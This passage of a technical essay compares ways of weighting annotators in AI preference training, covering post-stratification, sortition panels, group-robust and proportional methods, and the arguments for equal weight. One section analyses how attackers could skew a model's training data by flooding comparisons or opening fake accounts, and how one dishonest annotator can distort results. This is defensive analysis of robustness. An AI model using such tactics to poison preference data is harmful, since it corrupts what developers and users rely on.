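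Post-stratification reduces precision somewhat, because the result now relies more heavily on the smaller group. In this example, the effective number of annotators falls from 100 to 84. Stratified sampling avoids this loss, but only a developer who controls recruitment can use it.

People recruited in the right proportions may still contribute unequally. If the 50 recruits in the first group made 40 comparisons each and the 50 in the second made 10 each, volume weighting would give A a share of 0.54. This is further from the population's 0.45 than the share from the unbalanced group of annotators with equal weighting. A developer therefore needs to correct for both group mix and unequal participation, as the earlier formula for group weighting does.

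### Marginal quotas and small cells

Developers often set quotas for one attribute at a time. These marginal quotas can miss whole combinations of attributes. Suppose a population has equal numbers of young women, young men, older women and older men. A panel of 50 young women and 50 older men matches the population on both sex and age, but it includes no young men or older women. If young women and older men choose option A 70% of the time and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time, A's share is 0.7 on the panel and 0.5 in the population. Marginal quotas work well when the effects of the attributes add up, so that being young shifts the preferences of women and men by the same amount.

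Setting a quota for every combination of attributes would fix this, but the number of combinations, or cells, grows quickly. Seven attributes with three categories each make 2,187 cells, which is more than the number of annotators in most of the datasets described earlier. Many cells would therefore be empty, and weighting can't correct for a cell with no annotators in it.

Cells with very few people cause a different problem. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the population but only 2 of 1,000 annotators. Each of the two needs ten times the average weight, and their preferences have to represent the whole group's. Developers can merge small cells or cap the weights, but both bring back some of the original error.

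### Democratic Preference Optimization

Sana and colleagues combined quotas with the factor $1/N_i$ in a method called Democratic Preference Optimization. It uses sortition, which organisers use to choose the members of citizens' assemblies. An algorithm draws a panel by lottery from the possible panels that match the population on chosen attributes.

The researchers used PRISM, which records its annotators' demographics, and chose American adults as the target population. They set marginal quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, based on census estimates and, for religion, a Pew survey. Each category's share of the panel had to be between 0.9 and 1.1 times its share of the population. If women made up 51% of the population, for example, a panel of 145 would need between 67 and 81 women. The panel had 145 members because no larger one could meet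 all the quotas. The quotas for an attribute did not cover people who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say".

Many panels can satisfy the quotas, so the algorithm, called LEXIMIN, assigns each panel a probability. It sets these probabilities to make the lowest chance of selection for any annotator as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Annotators with the same quota attributes always have the same chance.

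Let $q_i$ be annotator $i$'s chance of selection, $m$ the size of the panel, and $L_i$ the average preference loss on that annotator's comparisons. The $1/N_i$ factor is inside this average. Sana and colleagues trained models in two ways. The Hard Panel method draws one panel $S$ and uses only its members' comparisons, while the Soft Panel method uses everyone's comparisons and weights people by their chance of selection:

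$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}}(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in S} L_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\sum_i q_i L_i}{\sum_i q_i}$$

Over many draws of the lottery, annotator $i$ is on the panel a fraction $q_i$ of the time, so the average Hard Panel loss is $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i q_i L_i$. This equals the Soft Panel loss because every panel has exactly $m$ members, which means the $q_i$ add up to $m$.

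With a single attribute, the Soft Panel method is the same as post-stratification. In the example with 70 and 30 annotators, if a panel has ten people from each group, members of the first group have a 10/70 chance of selection and members of the second have 10/30. These chances are in the same ratio as the weights of 0.71 and 1.67. With several attributes, the Soft Panel weights still come close to matching the population on each one, because every panel in the lottery meets the quotas.

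The researchers trained Llama base models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using DPO with a beta of 0.1 and the original base model as the reference policy. For comparison, they trained models on the full PRISM data without weights (volume weighting) and on US-Rep, a PRISM subset labelled as representative of the United States. Every trained model received 3,538 updates.

They tested the models against 75 principles for AI behaviour, which about 1,000 broadly representative American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times, in a new random order each time. A model's Borda score is the average number of the other four models that it beat. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

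| Training data | Annotators | Comparisons | Times training used each comparison | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | – | 1.488 |
| Full PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.930 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.006 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.118 |
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.459 |

In direct comparisons, Soft Panel beat Full PRISM 52.0% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. Hard Panel beat Full PRISM 61.8% of the time and US-Rep 57.6% of the time. The models ranked in the same order at all three sizes. The gap between Soft Panel and Full PRISM grew from 0.038 for the smallest model to 0.076 for the largest.

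### Explanations for the panel's lead

Sana and colleagues conclude that making the annotators more representative moves a model towards the values of a representative public. Their clearest evidence comes from Soft Panel and Full PRISM, which used the same comparisons for the same number of updates. The difference between them is small, however, and Soft Panel added both the demographic weights and the factor $1/N_i$. No model used $1/N_i$ alone, so the experiment can't separate their effects. PRISM is also a poor dataset for measuring the effect of equal weighting, because its participants were all asked for the same number of conversations.

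Demographic weighting probably doesn't explain most of Hard Panel's much larger lead. Hard Panel and Soft Panel have the same objective on average, yet their scores differ by 0.453, six times the difference between Soft Panel and Full PRISM. Soft Panel also scored below US-Rep despite using the same selection chances as Hard Panel. This is evidence against the researchers' suggestion that Hard Panel beat US-Rep because LEXIMIN protects people with rare combinations of attributes and gives similar people equal chances.

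The scores do rise with the number of times that training used each comparison. All the trained models received the same number of updates, so training repeated the smaller datasets more often. The repetition might have taught those models more about how to hold a conversation, which a base model has not been trained to do, and GPT-5.2 may have ranked their answers higher as a result.

Sana and colleagues checked whether the smaller datasets had changed the model more. They retrained Hard Panel with 2,200 updates and US-Rep with 2,100, so that the parameters moved about as far as in the other two models. The models' order stayed the same, with scores of 2.437 for Hard Panel and 2.122 for US-Rep. This rules out the size of the change as the main explanation, but not repetition, since training still used each of the panel's comparisons about 12 times.

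Luck is another possibility, because the researchers drew only one panel. Another panel with the same quotas would have included different people and might have scored lower. The confidence intervals show only how much the scores would vary with a different sample of GPT-5.2's rankings, not with a different panel.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. To find enough people, the researchers selected from all of PRISM's annotators, and only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in PRISM's United States group. Another 27 were in the United Kingdom group, and the rest were elsewhere. A married Protestant woman in Britain can fill the same quotas as one in Ohio, but their views on AI may differ. If closeness to the American public determined the scores, this panel would be unlikely to beat US-Rep.

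More training runs could separate these explanations. Researchers could train one model on all 1,394 annotators, weighted only by $1/N_i$, several on different sortition panels, and several on random groups of 145 people chosen without quotas. If the random groups scored as well as the panels, the quotas would not explain Hard Panel's lead.

### Equal votes for demographic groups

Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) gave demographic groups equal votes in a different way in *Whose Preferences?* (not the Stanford chapter of the same name). In their study of content moderation, annotators saw two similar comments that mentioned different groups of people and said whether it would be unfair to delete one but not the other.

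The researchers hired 1,000 people to judge 20 pairs each and added an older dataset in which people could judge as many pairs as they liked. They then trained one classifier on all the annotations, counting each annotation equally, and separate classifiers on annotations from different demographic groups. They combined the separate classifiers into an ensemble, giving each one vote on the final answer.

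The table shows how well each approach predicted the answers of different groups. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each of the two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Annotators in the test data | One classifier | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 66.1% |
| Male | 60.2% | 64.3% |
| Non-White | 56.5% | 60.5% |
| White | 63.0% | 68.4% |
| Under 38 | 55.8% | 55.6% |
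| 38 and over | 61.3% | 66.0% |
| Democrat | 57.7% | 61.4% |
| Independent | 66.0% | 70.6% |
| Republican | 61.7% | 63.1% |

Lerner and colleagues report significant improvements for eight of the nine groups. The improvement for Republicans is doubtful, because it is only 1.4 points and the margins of error are 1.4 and 1.6 points. When the researchers divided people by gender, race, age and politics together, the ensemble was significantly better for 9 of the 24 combinations and significantly worse for none.

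These results don't show that equal votes caused the improvement. Combining several classifiers often improves accuracy even when they all learn from similar people, because their errors partly cancel out. A fairer comparison would use an ensemble of the same size in which each classifier learned from a random sample of annotators. The ensemble also helped White annotators more than non-White ones, which widened the gap between them from 6.5 to 7.9 points.

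Giving a group its own classifier did not always predict its answers more accurately, either. The classifier trained on White annotators predicted non-White annotators' answers with 58.4% accuracy, while the one trained on non-White annotators reached 55.6%. The classifiers also learned from people's guesses about what the average American would say, because most of the older data did not include personal opinions. The experiment therefore measured beliefs about public opinion more than people's own preferences.

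The smallest of the 24 cells contained five non-White Republican women aged 38 or over. Balanced accuracy for them rose from 44.7%, somewhat worse than guessing, to 54.8%, somewhat better, with a margin of error of about 5 points on each figure. The paper gives their share of the annotators as 0.02%, but it was about 0.2%. Its figures for age also conflict. The cell sizes imply that 17% of the annotators were under 38, while an appendix gives 54%, so it is unclear whether the ensemble increased or reduced the influence of younger people.

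### Training for the worst-served group

A developer can also let the weights depend on how well the model serves each group. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_g)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the set of comparisons from group $g$. During training, the algorithm gives more weight to groups with high losses so far. It also corrects for the number of comparisons from each group, so a group does not lose influence by supplying less data. Within a group, it still weights people by volume.

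Suppose the busy annotator in the running example is one group and the other four are another. If both groups receive the same answers, the method rewards A and B equally, much like the even split that best protected the worst-off earlier. But Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to the prompt, so a model can learn a different answer for each group. The busy annotator could then get A and the others B, as long as the developer knows which group each user belongs to.

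In simulations with two groups, the researchers compared their robust method with weighting each group's data by the inverse of its size. When the groups differed only in size, inverse weighting did nearly as well as the robust method for the worse-served group. When the groups were the same size but one had preferences that were harder to learn, inverse weighting had no effect, and the robust method did better.

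They then trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a variant of DPO. Compared with ordinary training, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country, and the losses differed less between countries. The two worst-served countries were numbers two and five, which would be Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries. Egypt had 570 questions in the data and Japan had 712, compared with 309 for China. In that case, inverse weighting would have reduced Japan's influence even though the model was serving it badly.

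A group can have a high loss even when the model can't serve it any better. If a group is evenly split between A and B, a model that predicts the split exactly still has a loss of 0.69, while the loss for a group that prefers A 90% of the time could be as low as 0.33. The algorithm could therefore keep increasing the weight of a divided group without improving the model for it. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst case can reduce average performance, and describe a way to balance the two.

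### Answers in proportion to support

The methods so far change whose comparisons train the model, but the model may still give the majority's favourite answer almost every time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for a model that gives each response about as often as people rank it first. If 60% of people rank A first and 40% rank B first, the model should answer with A about 60% of the time.

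Their method does not need demographic labels or annotator identifiers. It relies on the fact that everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each alternative. The share of people who rank response $y$ first therefore cannot be larger than its lowest share of votes against any other response:

$$u(y) = \min_{y'\neq y} p(y \succ y'), \qquad \pi(y) = \frac{u(y)}{\sum_{y'} u(y')}$$

The model then gives each response with a probability proportional to this upper limit. In the earlier example, three annotators rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of the votes against each alternative, so its limit is 0.6. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its limit is 0.4. C never beats B, so its limit is 0. The model would answer with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, which matches the annotators' first choices. Under the Borda count, B would win.

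The match is not always exact, because different sets of rankings can produce the same votes. Kim and colleagues prove that when there are $M$ responses, no method based only on these votes can guarantee every response more than $2/M$ of its proportional share.

The researchers measured proportionality by dividing how often the model gives each response by the share of people who rank it first, then taking the lowest ratio across responses. Perfect proportionality would score 1. They also measured how often people would prefer the model's answer to a baseline's, which was a random choice for films and the original model's answer for text.

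| Test | Ordinary method: win rate | Ordinary method: proportionality | Proportional method: win rate | Proportional method: proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | 77.8% | 0 | 59.9% | 0.487 |
| Favourite colours | 85.7% | 0.000 | 61.6% | 0.088 |
| Level of expertise in answers | 77.0% | 0.132 | 76.1% | 0.143 |
| Style of answers | 84.8% | 0.379 | 84.0% | 0.501 |

The film test used real rankings by 1,297 people, and its ordinary method was RLHF. The other three tests involved training a language model with 3 billion parameters, and their ordinary method was DPO. Proportionality improved in every test, but the win rate fell substantially for films and colours. At least one colour still appeared less than a tenth as often as its support would justify. The colour preferences were simulated, and GPT-4.1 made the choices about expertise and style, so none of the language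 model results include human comparisons.

This method treats a response's share of the comparisons as its share of the people, which is wrong if some people supply more comparisons than others. With two responses, the limits are the two shares of the vote, so in the running example the model would answer with A 78% of the time under volume weighting and 42% under equal weighting. Developers would still need annotator identifiers to apply the factor $1/N_i$ before using this method.

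### Juries of predicted annotators

An earlier method makes the choice of groups explicit. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment for toxicity. A developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result.

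This gives each juror one vote, whether they rated 20 comments or 2,000. The number they rated affects only how accurately the system can predict their ratings, so the system may represent people with few ratings less faithfully. Gordon and colleagues trained it on 107,620 comments rated by 17,280 people, most of whom had rated 20 each.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members, as juries that matched the dataset's make-up. Using these juries changed the classification of 14% of the comments. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that gives one prediction for everyone.

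The accuracy figures show that people's ratings differ in ways that a model can learn, but not that the moderators chose the right juries. The method also has the small-cell problem, and the interface blocks any group with too few annotators to fill the requested places. A jury for a language model would be harder to build, because it would have to predict how each person would compare two long responses to any prompt.

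### Census-weighted evaluation

Developers can apply population weights when they compare finished models, even if they did not use them in training. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, did this for 28 models. The researchers, who work at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, recruited 23,404 participants in the United States and United Kingdom, using 22 strata based on country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic, talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, and answered five questions about which was better.

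The researchers fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. It gives each language model $j$ an overall skill $\theta_j$, plus an adjustment $v_{j,g}$ for each demographic group. They then used the census share $s_g$ of each group to calculate a skill for the whole population:

$$\theta_j^{\text{pop}} = \theta_j + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\sum_{g\,\in\,\text{age}} s_g v_{j,g} + \sum_{g\,\in\,\text{ethnicity}} s_g v_{j,g} + \sum_{g\,\in\,\text{politics}} s_g v_{j,g}\right)$$

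The factor $1/\sqrt{3}$ keeps the sum of the three adjustments on the same scale as a single adjustment. Because the adjustments are added, the researchers needed only the population's share of each age, ethnic and political group, not of every combination. However, the formula cannot represent a preference specific to, say, older Asian conservatives. The fitting procedure also pulls the adjustments towards zero when the data only weakly supports them. This keeps a few unusual answers from distorting a small group's result, but can make the group look more typical than it is.

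Small groups remain a concern despite the stratified recruitment. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analysed votes on 15 models from a larger version of the dataset. The largest ethnic group had 14,266 votes and the smallest had 1,392.

Age made the most difference to the rankings. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, most of which have since been superseded.

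Because of these differences, a sample with too many young people could produce a different ranking from the population's. How much the census weights changed this ranking depends on how far the participants' demographic mix differed from the census. Comparing the rankings with and without the weights would show the size of the change.

Petrova and colleagues let people take part more than once and pooled all the comparisons without the factor $1/N_i$, so someone who returned several times would have had more influence than someone of the same age, ethnicity and politics who took part once. This probably mattered little, because the dataset's 119,890 answers, at five per comparison, make about 24,000 comparisons, barely more than one per participant.

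## The arguments for and against equal weight

The argument for giving every annotator equal weight has three premises:

1. A model should reflect the preferences of the people it serves.
2. Those people have equal claims to influence it.
3. The number of comparisons someone supplies does not track the strength of that person's claim.

If all three premises are true, the number of comparisons a person makes should not determine how much influence they have. Each premise has its critics, and someone could accept all three and still deny that annotators should have equal weight.

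### Annotators as instruments or voters

Companies often pay annotators to apply standards that someone else wrote. OpenAI gave the InstructGPT contractors pages of guidance on which answers to rank as helpful, truthful and harmless. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, describes this guidance as the specification that actually shapes the choices. On this view, the contractors' job is to measure answers against the guidance, and their own preferences are not meant to count at all, so those preferences have no claim to equal weight.

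*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that annotators can have. In the first, called extension, they extend the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time to decide. In the second, they provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the third, they have authority, so their choices give the designers a reason to act even when the designers disagree.

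The right weights depend on the role annotators play. When they act as an extension of the designers, the designers can overrule any choice they dislike, so the best weights are those that reproduce the designers' judgments most accurately. When annotators provide evidence about a fact, the accurate ones should count for more. When they provide evidence about a community's views, they are a sample, and the weights should make the sample resemble the community. Equal weight has its strongest support when annotators have authority, because they then act as voters. Even then, Coyne treats majority rule only as a starting point and leaves the choice of rule to further moral argument.

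Volume weighting works well for instruments if their errors are random, because random errors cancel out over many comparisons. But someone who misreads the guidelines makes the same mistake repeatedly. If the busy annotator in the running example took "helpful" to mean "long", that mistake would have 80% of the weight, and more comparisons from the same person would not reduce the error. Designers can look for such mistakes by judging some pairs themselves and comparing their answers with the annotator's.

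Instructions leave room for personal taste, and the InstructGPT contractors often disagreed despite having the same instructions. Lambert lists as an open question whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. To the extent that they follow their own values, the developer still has to decide how to weight them. Outsiders can rarely check which they follow, because companies usually keep the instructions private.

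The wording of the task partly indicates the role. Coyne's examples include asking which response best fits company policy, which calls for extension, and asking whether the system should be able to produce an output at all, which calls for a decision. A developer who only asks people which response they prefer has collected preferences and needs a reason to weight them by volume or by person.

### Expertise and stakes

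Voting theorists usually require a rule to be anonymous, meaning that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask whether this democratic norm should apply to AI. They point out that some evaluators have more experience than others, and that some may have influenced one another, so their opinions are not independent.

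Anonymity alone does not support equal weighting, because volume weighting is anonymous too. If the busy annotator swapped all 80 comparisons for another annotator's 5, A would still get 78%. Whoever hands in the larger set has more influence. Anonymity is enough to give voters equal influence in an election because everyone has one ballot, but when annotators hand in different numbers of comparisons, equal influence also requires the principle that a larger set should not count for more.

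Expertise is a good reason to give some people extra weight on some questions. A cardiologist can judge better than most people whether an answer about blood pressure is correct, but has no special claim to decide how friendly it should sound. Giving experts more weight on everything would wrongly treat their factual knowledge as a reason to give them more influence over the model in general.

People also differ in how much an answer affects them. Advice about wheelchair access matters most to people who use wheelchairs, and it seems unfair to give their preferences no more weight than anyone else's. One reply is that nobody can measure such differences reliably. If people could gain influence by saying that an answer affects them badly, many would say so, and whoever judged their claims would have great power over the result. This reply supports equal weight as a default, but the argument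 is weaker where a developer can easily identify the people affected.

### Ratings, use and need

How much preference data paid annotators provide depends mostly on their contracts, pay and free time, none of which gives anyone a stronger claim to influence the result. Volume may be a better reason for extra weight among product users, because it partly reflects how much they depend on the product.

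The number of ratings is a poor measure of use, since some people rate nearly everything and others almost nothing. Use is also a poor measure of need. A person who asks one question about a biopsy result may have more at stake than someone who asks for fifty recipes. And people may use a model rarely because it serves them badly, in which case weighting by use would give them the least influence.

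Even a company that wants to improve its average answer would do better to weight each person's ratings by how much that person uses the product, which it can measure from its records, than by how many ratings they gave.

### People who never annotate

Giving each annotator equal weight does not give equal weight to everyone the model affects, because people who supply no comparisons still have no influence.

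Many people affected by a system do not use it. Stanford divides the people with a stake in a system into direct users, others affected by its decisions, its designers and society at large. The conference assistant learns from reviewers, but authors receive the reviews. If most reviewers liked harsh comments, giving each reviewer equal weight would still produce harsh reviews, however much the authors disliked them.

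The premises therefore support equal weight among the people served, and among annotators only if they resemble those people. Coyne similarly argues that annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population, and probably only if the designers have agreed to be bound. A thousand users who happened to click a rating button meet neither condition, so giving them one vote each would not make the result democratic.

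Demographic quotas can make the annotators more representative of the population. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest predicting ratings, much as jury learning does, for a set of profiles that represents everyone with a stake. People who never rated anything would then have equal weight through their profiles. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that any preference model has to generalise from annotators to a wider population, as well as to new prompts and responses.

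Conitzer and colleagues also mention liquid democracy, in which people can hand their influence to someone else, who can pass it on again. There would then be a good reason to give more weight to an annotator who represented 200 other people. Volume weighting produces similar inequalities in influence, but nobody has agreed to them.

None of this favours volume weighting. It comes closer to the public's view than equal weight does only if the busiest annotators happen to compensate for the people missing from the data, and a developer who relies on that needs evidence about the public.

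### Proposition 3.1

A person's choices depend only on the differences between the rewards they assign to responses, so comparisons can't reveal the overall level of those rewards. Shirali and colleagues therefore require any rule for combining people's rewards to rank responses the same way whatever those levels are.

The table shows three rules applied to two people. In the last two columns, both of the second person's rewards are 4 higher, which doesn't change anyone's choices.

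| | A | B | A, after adding 4 | B, after adding 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person's reward | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Second person's reward | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Lowest reward | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Product | 5 | 6 | 25 | 14 |

The average favours A by 0.5 both times. The other two rules switch from B to A, although the two sets of rewards describe identical behaviour.

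In Proposition 3.1, Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only affine rules avoid this problem. An affine rule is a weighted sum plus a constant:

$$f(r_1,\dots,r_n) = c + \sum_i w_i\,r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is person $i$'s reward for a response and $w_i$ is that person's weight. Adding 4 to all of one person's rewards adds $4w_i$ to the total for every response, so the differences between responses stay the same. The proof works in the other direction. It begins by requiring that the gap between two responses' totals depend only on how much each person's reward differs between them. If the rule is also continuous or never falls when rewards rise, it must be a weighted sum. (The exponential of a weighted sum would rank responses in the same order, but changing the unknown levels would change how strongly it counts against the penalty for leaving the reference policy.)

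The result rules out maximising the lowest reward and maximising the product of rewards (Nash welfare), but it does not determine the weights. In the table, equal weights favour A by 0.5, while weights of 0.2 and 0.8 favour B by 1. Both rules are affine, as is a rule that gives all the weight to one annotator.

Shirali and colleagues choose equal weights for a separate, moral reason. They say that weighting people unequally requires "strong justifications" and is rare in practice. Developers may rarely set unequal weights deliberately, but weighting by volume creates them by default, as it did when Anthropic's busiest crowdworkers received more weight than the others.

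The proposition also assumes the list of people has already been chosen, so it cannot determine whether that list should contain contractors, users or the authors who receive an assistant's reviews.

The proposition has two further limits. First, it applies only to rules that score a response using nothing but people's rewards for that response. The Borda count, which DPO follows, also depends on the alternatives, so it falls outside the proposition even though the unknown levels don't affect it. Second, extra assumptions can fix the levels. Halpern and colleagues describe research in which two comparisons per annotator are enough, under certain conditions, to optimise any welfare rule, including the product. That research removes the uncertainty by assuming that each person's rewards can be calculated from a response's features without a separate constant for the person. A developer who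 wants to protect the worst-off has to defend an assumption of this kind or ask people how acceptable a response is in absolute terms.

### Flooding and fake accounts

Some people will try to influence a model dishonestly, either by flooding the dataset with comparisons from one account under volume weighting or by opening many accounts under equal weighting. Conitzer and colleagues call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several names, and they note that this property matters for online votes.

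Suppose 1,000 honest users supply 10 comparisons each, and an attacker wants half of the total weight. The table shows the minimum amount of each resource the attacker would need.

| Rule | Accounts | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Volume weighting | 1 | 10,000 |
| Equal weighting | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Volume weighting with a cap of 10 per account | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Equal weighting prevents one account from dominating by submitting many comparisons, since an account with 10,000 comparisons would have only about 0.1% of the weight. But it also gives each fake account more influence. A thousand fake accounts with one comparison each would have half the weight, compared with 9% under volume weighting.

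No rule that weights accounts only by their number of comparisons can prevent both flooding, where an attacker submits many comparisons from one account, and splitting, where the attacker spreads them across many accounts. Let $w(N)$ be the weight of an account with $N$ comparisons. Flooding gains nothing only if $w(N) \le w(1)$, and splitting gains nothing only if $w(N) \ge N\,w(1)$. For two or more comparisons, these conditions conflict unless every account has zero weight. A cap on each account's weight can still make an attack harder, because the attacker then needs both many accounts and many comparisons.

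Which attack is easier depends on the setting. A company that pays annotators and checks their identity makes extra accounts hard to create, so equal weighting is fairly safe there. On a public website where anyone can register in seconds, equal weighting without identity checks could be worse than volume weighting.

Neither rule stops people from lying. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three people who rate a response on a scale from 0 to 10. Two of them honestly give it 6. The third thinks it deserves 3 but gives it 0, which pulls the average down from 5 to 4. Using the median removes this incentive, because it stays at 6 either way. But one person could still shift the median by submitting repeated ratings. If the third person could submit 3 three times, the median would fall to 3.

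In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study lying when everyone supplies the same number of comparisons, so weighting by volume and weighting by person are equivalent. They prove that one dishonest annotator can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, the annotator disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

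Removing every incentive to lie can also reduce the average reward. With $k$ annotators, any method that does so may achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward in the worst case, or a fifth with five annotators. Such a method must always follow one person or always choose from the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates each annotator's reward separately and uses the median of the estimates. Under further assumptions, this leaves only a small incentive to lie.

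### Two specialists and 48 lay raters

Suppose two specialists and 48 lay raters each compare the same two answers about whether two drugs are safe together. Both specialists choose the correct answer, but 29 of the lay raters prefer the wrong one, which sounds more confident. The correct answer gets 21 of the 50 votes, or 42%. Because each person supplied one comparison, weighting by volume and weighting by person give the same result, and both train the model towards the wrong answer.

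Volume weighting would do better if the specialists annotated the most. If they supplied 120 comparisons each on questions like this and the lay raters supplied 5 each, the specialists would have half the weight, and correct answers would win about 70% of the comparisons. But if the specialists were too busy with patients to annotate much, volume weighting would reduce their influence.

Because the question has a correct answer, it makes more sense to treat the choices as evidence. Conitzer and colleagues mention weighted majority rules as a possible alternative to anonymity. If people's errors are independent, the best weights for a question with two possible answers are proportional to

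$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is a person's usual rate of correct answers. A specialist who is right 95% of the time would have about 15 times the weight of a lay rater who is right 55% of the time. The two specialists would then outweigh the lay raters' margin of ten votes. In practice, lay raters who fall for the same confident tone are not independent, which is a further reason to trust them less on this question.

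But the specialists should not have 15 times the weight on everything. Patients know better than specialists whether an explanation is clear to them, and how much risk to accept for relief depends partly on values. Coyne recommends separating such dimensions and designing the annotation for each. Here, specialists could judge accuracy while a representative group of patients judged clarity and tone.

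### A user who rates everything

Suppose 999 users of a product each receive 200 answers and rate 10 of them. One enthusiast receives 6,000 answers and rates 5,000. The enthusiast's influence depends heavily on the rule:

| What has equal weight | Enthusiast's share of the weight |
|---|---|
| Ratings | 33% |
| Answers received | 2.9% |
| People | 0.1% |

The enthusiast uses the product 30 times as much as anyone else but supplies 500 times as many ratings. Volume weighting therefore gives this person too much weight, even if the company wants to weight people by how much they use the product. The company can correct this by dividing the weight of each rating by the share of answers that the person rates, which is 5% for most users and 83% for the enthusiast.

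Equal weighting is right if the company wants to represent its users as individuals. An enthusiast who submits many ratings loses almost all influence, but has no obvious complaint. Only greater use or need would justify a larger share, and most of the extra ratings reflect neither.

### A minority with few but consistent raters

Shirali and colleagues describe a case in which 90% of people slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive. Choosing it over the alternative raises the reward of each person in the majority by 0.5 units and lowers that of each person in the minority by 10.5. Suppose 90 annotators from the majority compare the two responses 20 times each, and 10 from the minority do so 5 times each. The minority almost always rejects the offensive response.

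| Rule | Minority's weight | Offensive response's share of comparisons | Average change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume weighting | 2.7% | 61% | +0.20 |
| Equal weighting | 10% | 56% | −0.60 |

Ordinary preference training depends on the share of comparisons each response wins, so the model would learn to prefer the offensive response under both rules. The minority would need about 20% of the weight, twice its share of the population, to win by votes alone. Equal weighting changes the outcome only if the developer also accounts for how strongly people feel. Both are needed, because under volume weighting the offensive response also has the higher average reward.

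With equal weights, the average reward favours the inoffensive response only if each member of the minority loses more than 4.5 units from the offensive one. People with a loss that large would choose the offensive response about 1% of the time. If all 50 of the minority's comparisons went against it, that would suggest a strong objection but would not prove a loss above 4.5 units. People who would choose the offensive response 3% of the time, which corresponds to a loss of only 3.5 units, would still have about a one in five chance of rejecting it in all 50 comparisons.

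More comparisons from the minority would help, and so would asking a different question. Coyne suggests asking whether an output is so offensive that the system should not be able to produce it. Halpern and colleagues also mention research that uses the time people take to choose as a sign of how strongly they feel.

### Documenting gains and losses

Neither rule is right for every purpose, so Stanford proposes that developers record who gains and who loses from their choice. The table compares the sample entry from Stanford's template, which covers DPO with a volume-weighted reference policy, with a possible entry for equal weighting. The template also has a blank space for the developer's justification.

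| | Volume weighting (Stanford's entry) | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Value put first | Statistical efficiency | Equal influence for each annotator |
| Value sacrificed | Equal influence for groups | Influence in proportion to use, and often precision |
| Who benefits | High-volume annotators, such as seniors and native speakers | People who supplied few comparisons |
| Who is harmed | Low-volume annotators, such as juniors and non-native speakers | High-volume annotators, including any experts among them |
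| Steps to reduce harm | Minimum quotas for under-represented groups | Identity checks, and separate expert judgments of accuracy |

Developers should test such entries against their data. For example, the efficiency that Stanford credits to volume weighting can disappear when the annotators are a sample from a population whose tastes vary. A useful record would also name the target population, report how concentrated the comparisons are among annotators, and give the main results under both weighting rules.

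People who don't annotate should also have a say in the record. Stanford recommends involving affected communities early, showing them results for each group and asking whether the differences are acceptable. For the conference assistant, that means asking authors as well as reviewers, and giving both a way to report bad suggestions once it is in use.
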